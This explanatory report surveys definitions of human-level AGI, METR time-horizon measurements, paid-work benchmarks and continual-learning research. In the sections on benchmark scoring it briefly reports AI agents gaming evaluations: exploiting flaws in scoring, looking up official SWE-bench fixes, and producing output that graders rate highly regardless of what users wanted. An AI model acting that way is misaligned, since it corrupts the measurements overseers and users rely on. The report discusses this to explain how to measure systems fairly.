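# Human-level artificial general intelligence: is it near, is it needed, and what do current systems still lack?

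## What counts as human-level AGI, and what exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, as opposed to physical ones. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess (Deep Blue) or predicting the structure of proteins (AlphaFold). Narrow systems have beaten the best people in their fields since the 1990s. An AGI would have to handle the full range of problems an ordinary person can think through, including ones its makers did not anticipate.

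*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Researchers and companies have since applied it to quite different kinds of machine, which causes a good part of the argument over whether AGI is near.

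### How developers build current systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build the systems at issue from large models, in stages. In pretraining, a model gradually learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Many models also use extra computation for each question to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. Finally, developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way of working through a task. With a harness, the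 model can work as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. A system includes this kind of software as well as the model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

### Four families of definition

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families: those based on breadth of tasks, the ability to learn new tasks, a list of faculties, or a single underlying mechanism. Kriuk considers none of them satisfactory by itself.

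In public debate, most people think of AGI as broad ability. Legg and Goertzel described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Kriuk adds that a very large collection of narrow skills could nearly meet the definition and still lack whatever it was meant to capture.

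OpenAI's 2018 charter uses economic value to measure breadth, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value can be measured, but Morris and colleagues note that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that a capable system earns nothing until someone deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object similarly to a cruder test that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has brought in billions but is not generally intelligent. OpenAI's own wording also varies. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the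 principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 deal increasingly with the present and less with a future AGI.

"Levels of AGI", the Google DeepMind framework that Morris and colleagues proposed, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, in five steps above "No AI":

| Level | Performance |
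|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other things, and therefore Emerging overall. They leave out consciousness and do not require a body, but they treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Other definitions of AGI fall at different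 levels of the grid. Legg's corresponds best to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for having only two values for generality and proposed five degrees instead.

Another family of definitions centres on learning. The roboticist Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that has no fixed speciality but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. In Aguilera Briones's summary (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks, so a huge stock of skills counts for little if each one took a huge amount of training. The weakness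 of these definitions is that "learning" is ambiguous. Kriuk asks whether it includes picking up a task from examples in the user's prompt, or only fine-tuning and retraining. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig accepted the broader meaning and argued that the language models of that year already were AGI, partly because they could learn from a handful of examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a system must also be reliably correct at the many tasks it attempts.

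Psychologists have long broken human intelligence down into components, and some definitions of AGI draw on those components. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information, which they separate from retrieving what is already stored. Burnell and colleagues list a different ten, including attention, learning, memory, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition, and they would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The difference between the two lists supports Kriuk's complaint that such a list is never complete. Combining the scores is also difficult, because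 a plain average lets strength in nine abilities hide the absence of the tenth, whereas in people, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), an extreme deficit in one domain typically impairs the whole.

The most mathematical proposals look for one principle from which all the abilities would follow. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain the best-known case, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

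Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter formulated, achieves the highest possible score by definition. It is also incomputable: no machine can run it, and real systems can only approximate it. The formula has no mark at which human level begins, so Genewein and colleagues use it as a theoretical backdrop and fall back on breadth for their working definition of AGI, median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

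### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system could prove research-level theorems but be unable to retain what it learned last week. Its mathematical ability is plausible, since Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI has already produced, many with proofs that a computer can check. The system could also handle most other desk work adequately when someone supplies the background each time.

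| Definition | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel | Whether AGI must do all typical cognitive tasks or only most | Fails on "all", since people routinely build on last week's learning; may pass on "most" |
| OpenAI's charter | Whether it outperforms people at most paid work | Open; theorems alone prove little here |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether learning a skill includes keeping it | If so, short of Competent AGI, though at least Exceptional as a narrow mathematician |
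| Chollet | How little experience it needs to pick up a new skill | Could do well, even if the skill is gone a week later |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Long-term memory storage, one of ten required abilities | Fails |
| Legg–Hutter score | Average reward over all computable tasks, long ones included | Loses points; no pass mark exists |

Changing the software around a model, known as its harness, can change some of these verdicts even if the model stays the same. For example, a system that can save notes to a file and read them days later might count as remembering. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model then becomes more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a calculator made a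 person more intelligent. Their choice seems right for everyday purposes, since people use whole systems, but it does not settle whether a file of notes can do everything human memory does.

Aguilera Briones ran a comparable exercise on a real claim, that generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a performance-based definition. It did not hold under psychometric or skill-acquisition definitions or the "Levels of AGI" framework, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether the systems replace labour. One person chose the definitions and scored them, and nobody has repeated the exercise independently, so it is more an illustration than a finding. The systems have also changed since then.

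### Possible, feasible, necessary

People arguing about AGI often switch between three questions: whether it is possible, whether anyone can build it within a few years, and whether anyone needs it.

Whether human-level AGI is possible in principle is a separate question from when it might arrive. The usual argument that it is possible starts from the conjecture, which Genewein and colleagues call widely accepted, that a Turing machine, the idealised model of a digital computer, can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If the brain is such a process, some program could do what the brain does, even if nobody yet knows how to write it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that machines could reach human-level intelligence, but most AI researchers think they can.

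Answering yes to that question does not settle whether AGI is feasible. Kriuk, for instance, says that AGI is not impossible but that pursuing it directly is premature, because doing so presupposes solutions to problems such as learning from little data, coping with situations unlike those in training, and acquiring new knowledge without losing the old. Others expect more computing power and steady engineering to gradually overcome the same problems. This is an empirical disagreement about methods, money and time.

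Whether AGI is necessary depends on the purpose. For scientific progress, AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be enough to solve one well-defined problem, but research that involves choosing questions and learning from years of failed attempts may demand more. For economic gain, Genewein and colleagues argue that falling costs alone would turn the cognitive work that today's AI can do into a cheap commodity, even if the best models stopped improving. In its charter, OpenAI also expected broad effects on society before AGI. AGI would not be sufficient for general societal change either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality alone does not drive such change, and that a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

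Staying ahead of other countries or companies is a different kind of goal, because success depends on how rivals do. A firm can lead its market with systems well short of AGI if its rivals' systems are worse. But if the first AGI brought a large and lasting economic or military advantage, a government could think it necessary to build it first even while doubting that the public needs it. OpenAI was concerned enough about such a race to promise in its charter that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

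### Why agreement on the facts does not produce agreement on the distance

Two people can agree on every result and failure in a month of the theorem prover's work and still disagree about whether it is close to human-level AGI, because they define the term differently. One requires only most cognitive tasks, accepts the file of notes as memory and compares the system with the median adult, so she finds little missing. The other requires every faculty to reach human level in the model itself, and concludes that it still lacks memory, one of the most basic. The choice of human matters as much as the choice of task. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to perform all cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Kriuk calls a system narrow if a person has to adapt it to new circumstances, however many tasks it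 can do. Such differences in definition also shift the dates that experts give in surveys.

Something like this happened in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones, the parties largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about capabilities will not necessarily end such disputes, because the definitions reflect different judgements about what is worth measuring. This argument is persuasive for systems with very uneven abilities. It would matter much less for a system that scored in the 99th percentile of people on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, because that system would satisfy most of the definitions above.

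A shared definition would not end the argument either. Suppose both observers agree that AGI must retain what it learns. She may think engineers can add lasting memory to the harness and improve it with each release, while he expects it to require a training method nobody has found yet. They now disagree about how hard the problem is, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

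## How large is the measured gap between current systems and people?

The best-known measurements of the gap express it in working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, finds out how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. It was under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By spring 2026 the leading model's horizon had reached about 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. However, in July 2026 the best agent matched a human professional on only 16% of paid freelance projects. Much of the dispute over how far AI has come is about which of these results deserves more weight.

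### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

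METR then gives the tasks to a model inside a harness, six times each, and a program scores every attempt. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the curve predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

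The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

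### The series so far, and why it is hard to extend

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing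 evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago.

The longer series covers only tasks that a program can check. The table's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, so small differences between the earlier and later rows mean little.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
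|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

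The interval that Lee (2026) reports for Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest problems. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model completes about half the time. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the tasks under four minutes and 94% of those between 16 minutes and about an hour, so more short tasks would add almost no information. METR had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

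The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks talk of models "breaking" the graph is misguided. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95%, and that 50% is a low standard for reliable work. He is right that the tasks can still be used to distinguish between models at higher success rates. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates so far.

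METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on passing or failing a fixed set of tasks. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had been spending roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and this is a single contest that people had already optimised heavily. Still, the result fits METR's earlier findings that agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people as budgets grow.

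### When would the horizon reach a month or a year?

METR added the 16-hour result to its chart in May 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models would reach a working month of 167 hours around July 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028. Reaching a month takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings, which is about 14 months. Reaching a year takes about 7 doublings, or about 28 months.

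METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. In January the doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series from 2019. The starting point has probably moved as well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index, and METR has not measured it.

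| Starting horizon and doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours, 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 16 hours, 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours, 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |
| 35 hours (middle of Todd's estimate), 4 months | 9 months | 23 months |

The steady growth rate is the best-supported part of this calculation. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The estimate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested. A good fit to past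 data also cannot rule out a slowdown, because a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential in its early stages.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it did. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started in the range where difficulty hardly rose, which probably made the early rise in time horizons look more impressive than it was. This problem does not affect growth between one hour and 16 hours, but nobody knows whether the same relation between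 human time and difficulty holds at hundreds of hours.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would shift the dates by about five months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider, running from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months. Requiring 80% success would lower the Mythos Preview horizon to about four hours, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, and push the dates back another eight months.

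The people METR times are also new to the work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, because they don't know the project and have no colleagues to ask. Someone who knows the code well may finish much faster, up to ten times faster according to Naam. At that speed, a 16-hour task on METR's scale could take the person whose job it is less than two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers.

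A bigger assumption is that horizons on software tasks carry over to other work. METR (2026) found that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Even if horizons for software and computer use grew at the same rate, computer use would lag by 21 to 27 months. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin notes, and METR acknowledges, that a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. So a 2,000-hour horizon on these tasks would not by itself amount to AGI.

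Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, which implies that the task length agents could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. If that length doubled every four months, it would more than triple in seven, and these figures are too coarse to rule that out.

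Naam reads the same kind of data much less favourably. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real internal tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply. This is strong evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary professional work. It is weaker evidence of slow progress, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

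### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in roughly 40%. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Later scores may not be comparable. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) lists charts for GPT-6.2 that include an internal "DGPval v2", apparently a revised version of the test.

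The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent's work must be good enough for a paying client to accept. The score, called the "automation rate", is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

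When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* identifies that agent as Manus and reports scores of 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. By July 2026, the best score was 16.1%, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Decoder attributes that score to Claude Fable 5 and lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best result rose steeply in nine months, from about six acceptable projects to about 39, but the best agent still failed on about five projects in six.

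GPT-5 scored roughly 40% on GDPval but 1.7% on the RLI, although both test paid work. One reason is that GDPval tasks mostly involve documents and other office products, while many RLI projects need three-dimensional models, video or sound, which language models handle less well. Another is the size of the projects. As an invented example, suppose that a project has ten parts, that the client will reject it if any part is bad, and that an agent gets each part right 83% of the time, independently. The agent will complete only 16% of the projects, but it would score 83% on a test that graded the parts separately. A model can therefore do most of a job well and still rarely deliver one that a client would pay for.

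Neither test shows whether AI can replace a worker. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both, and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. An employee often has to work out what the client needs and notice when those needs change. The RLI seems to be the better guide to whether an agent can take over a whole project, and GDPval to whether it can help someone who has already divided the project into tasks.

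### Scoring ten human abilities

Scores on finished work don't show which ability a system lacked when it failed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to identify the missing abilities by testing each of the ten in their definition separately, with tasks modelled on psychological tests for people. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system needs 100 to meet the definition.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
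|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It scored no higher on long-term memory storage because, like GPT-4, it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long prompts as a workaround for this weakness, not as memory. These scores are now out of date, because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5.

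The total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but that does not show that speed matters as much as reasoning. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63.

A plain average can hide a missing ability, whatever the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore rescored the same results with a range of averages, some of which penalise weak areas much more heavily, and GPT-5 dropped to about 24%. That penalty is reasonable for a system that has to replace a person, but harsh for one that works alongside a person with a good memory. The ten separate scores are more informative than either total because they show where the system needs help.

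### What can go wrong with a score

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Errors in the test can make this happen well below 100%. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, a model is given a bug report from an open-source project, and its fix counts as correct if the project's automatic tests pass. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the problems, and discarded about two thirds of them because the descriptions were vague or the tests unfair. It released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified.

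Many of those 500 problems were also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model scored 80%, faulty tests might therefore account for much of the remaining 20%.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the official fix can pass a faulty test that would reject a correct solution the model worked out itself. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

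Agents can also cheat during the test. In 2025 researchers found that some had looked up the official SWE-bench fix in the project's later history, which the test environment had left accessible. METR uses language models and keywords to search its own runs for cheating, and several people then check the suspicious ones. It also keeps some tasks private and uses only providers that will not retain the data. Human judges, like those who score the RLI, can accept a correct solution that an automatic test would reject, but they are slower and more expensive. AI graders could replace them, but agents can exploit those too. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what such a grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

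## Can current systems learn new things as people do?

Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. Prominent researchers name it, or lasting memory, more often than anything else when they list what current AI lacks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, did so in an April 2026 interview summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, did so in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the missing ability persistent memory, and Kriuk includes continual learning among seven open problems that any AGI would need to have solved. François Chollet puts more weight on how little experience a system needs to learn something new, as does the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded,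 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Missing ability | Who names it |
|---|---|
| Continual learning or lasting memory | Hassabis, Karpathy, Patel, LeCun, Kriuk |
| Reasoning or planning | Hassabis, LeCun, Kriuk |
| Learning from little experience | Chollet, Kriuk |
| Coping with situations unlike the training data | Chollet, Kriuk |
| Adapting without human help | Chollet, Kriuk |
| Consistency | Hassabis |
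| Knowing what it does not know | Kriuk |
| Inferring what an instruction means | Kriuk |
| Understanding the physical world | LeCun |
| Handling images and using a computer | Karpathy |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, because these people read and interview one another. Most of them also wrote their lists before September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models on the best-known test of learning.

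### Why new training erases old skills

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers. Training on new material adjusts the same weights that hold the old skills, and nothing in the new material penalises the model for losing those skills. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

An invented model with two weights shows how learning one answer can make an earlier one wrong. The model's answer to question A is the sum of its weights, and its answer to question B is the first weight alone. The correct answers are 2 and 3. After training on A, both weights are 1, which gives the right answer to A. Training on B then raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the model now answers A with 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on B alone doesn't change the second weight, because the answer to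 B doesn't depend on it.

One remedy is to make the important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). A model that has already learned task A trains on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B(θ) is the model's error on B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and Fᵢ estimates how much performance on A depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects the old skill. The method lets weights that hardly affect A move freely and pulls important ones back towards their old values. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to A. If λ and both values of F are 1, and L_B is half the squared error, the first weight settles at 2 and the model's answers to both questions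 are off by 1. The method protects each weight separately, so it doesn't account for A depending only on their sum.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. It would lead the two-weight model to weights of 3 and −1, because the model would train on both questions at once. But developers have to keep the old data or generate a substitute for it, and repeat some of the old training with every update.

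Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. That prevents forgetting, but the system keeps growing and has to select which weights to use. Kriuk points out that continual-learning methods usually assume someone marks where one task ends and the next begins, though in most real uses nobody does.

Recent work has reduced forgetting substantially. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots most specific to the new facts. The model's score on an older set of questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights and taught the model about as much. But even an 11% loss would be serious if it recurred with every update.

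In another approach, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) trained a model to write its own study notes about a passage and then update its weights on those notes. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passage itself. But the note-writing model gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

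Some systems update their weights while they work on a single problem, which researchers call test-time training. They build a small training set from the examples in the problem, train on it and then answer. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this technique scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original test, in a 2024 contest. Such systems usually discard the changes before the next problem, so they don't build on what they learned.

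### How notes and long prompts stand in for memory

Most AI products don't change the model's weights between releases. Instead, they put the relevant information into the model's context, the text and images it can take into account at one time. A model can pick up a rule from its context and apply it immediately, but it loses the rule once that text is gone.

Context is also limited. A screen in an ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 cells. If each cell took up one token, the unit of text that models process, a context of one million tokens would hold about 244 screens, and a long game would soon fill it. Even assistants with very large contexts lose track of important details in long conversations, according to Tom's Guide.

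Developers work around the limit in several ways. Compaction replaces older material with a summary. Retrieval keeps the material in a searchable store and brings back whatever seems relevant. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes two harnesses. One, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search its own record of a game. In the other, from the company Symbolica AI, helper agents played and sent short summaries to a coordinator. Both harnesses solved all three games that were public at the time.

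These methods work well when someone can write down what matters and knows when to look it up. But a summary can omit a crucial detail, and a search finds nothing if the model fails to recognise a problem it has met before. Patel objects that much skill cannot be written down. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student, who has never played, written advice.

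For some tasks, though, written advice helps a lot. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a post for the software company Agno, Bedi (2026) reports that a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 on the 25 public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced, compared with a human baseline of 95.4. A manual from an agent that has already won a game may give away much of the solution, so this is better evidence that models can pass on knowledge than that they can discover it.

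### How much experience do models need?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so a fair comparison must account for a system's experience and built-in knowledge. If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after an hour and the other after a year, the first is more intelligent in this sense. The ARC Prize Foundation applies the idea to AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

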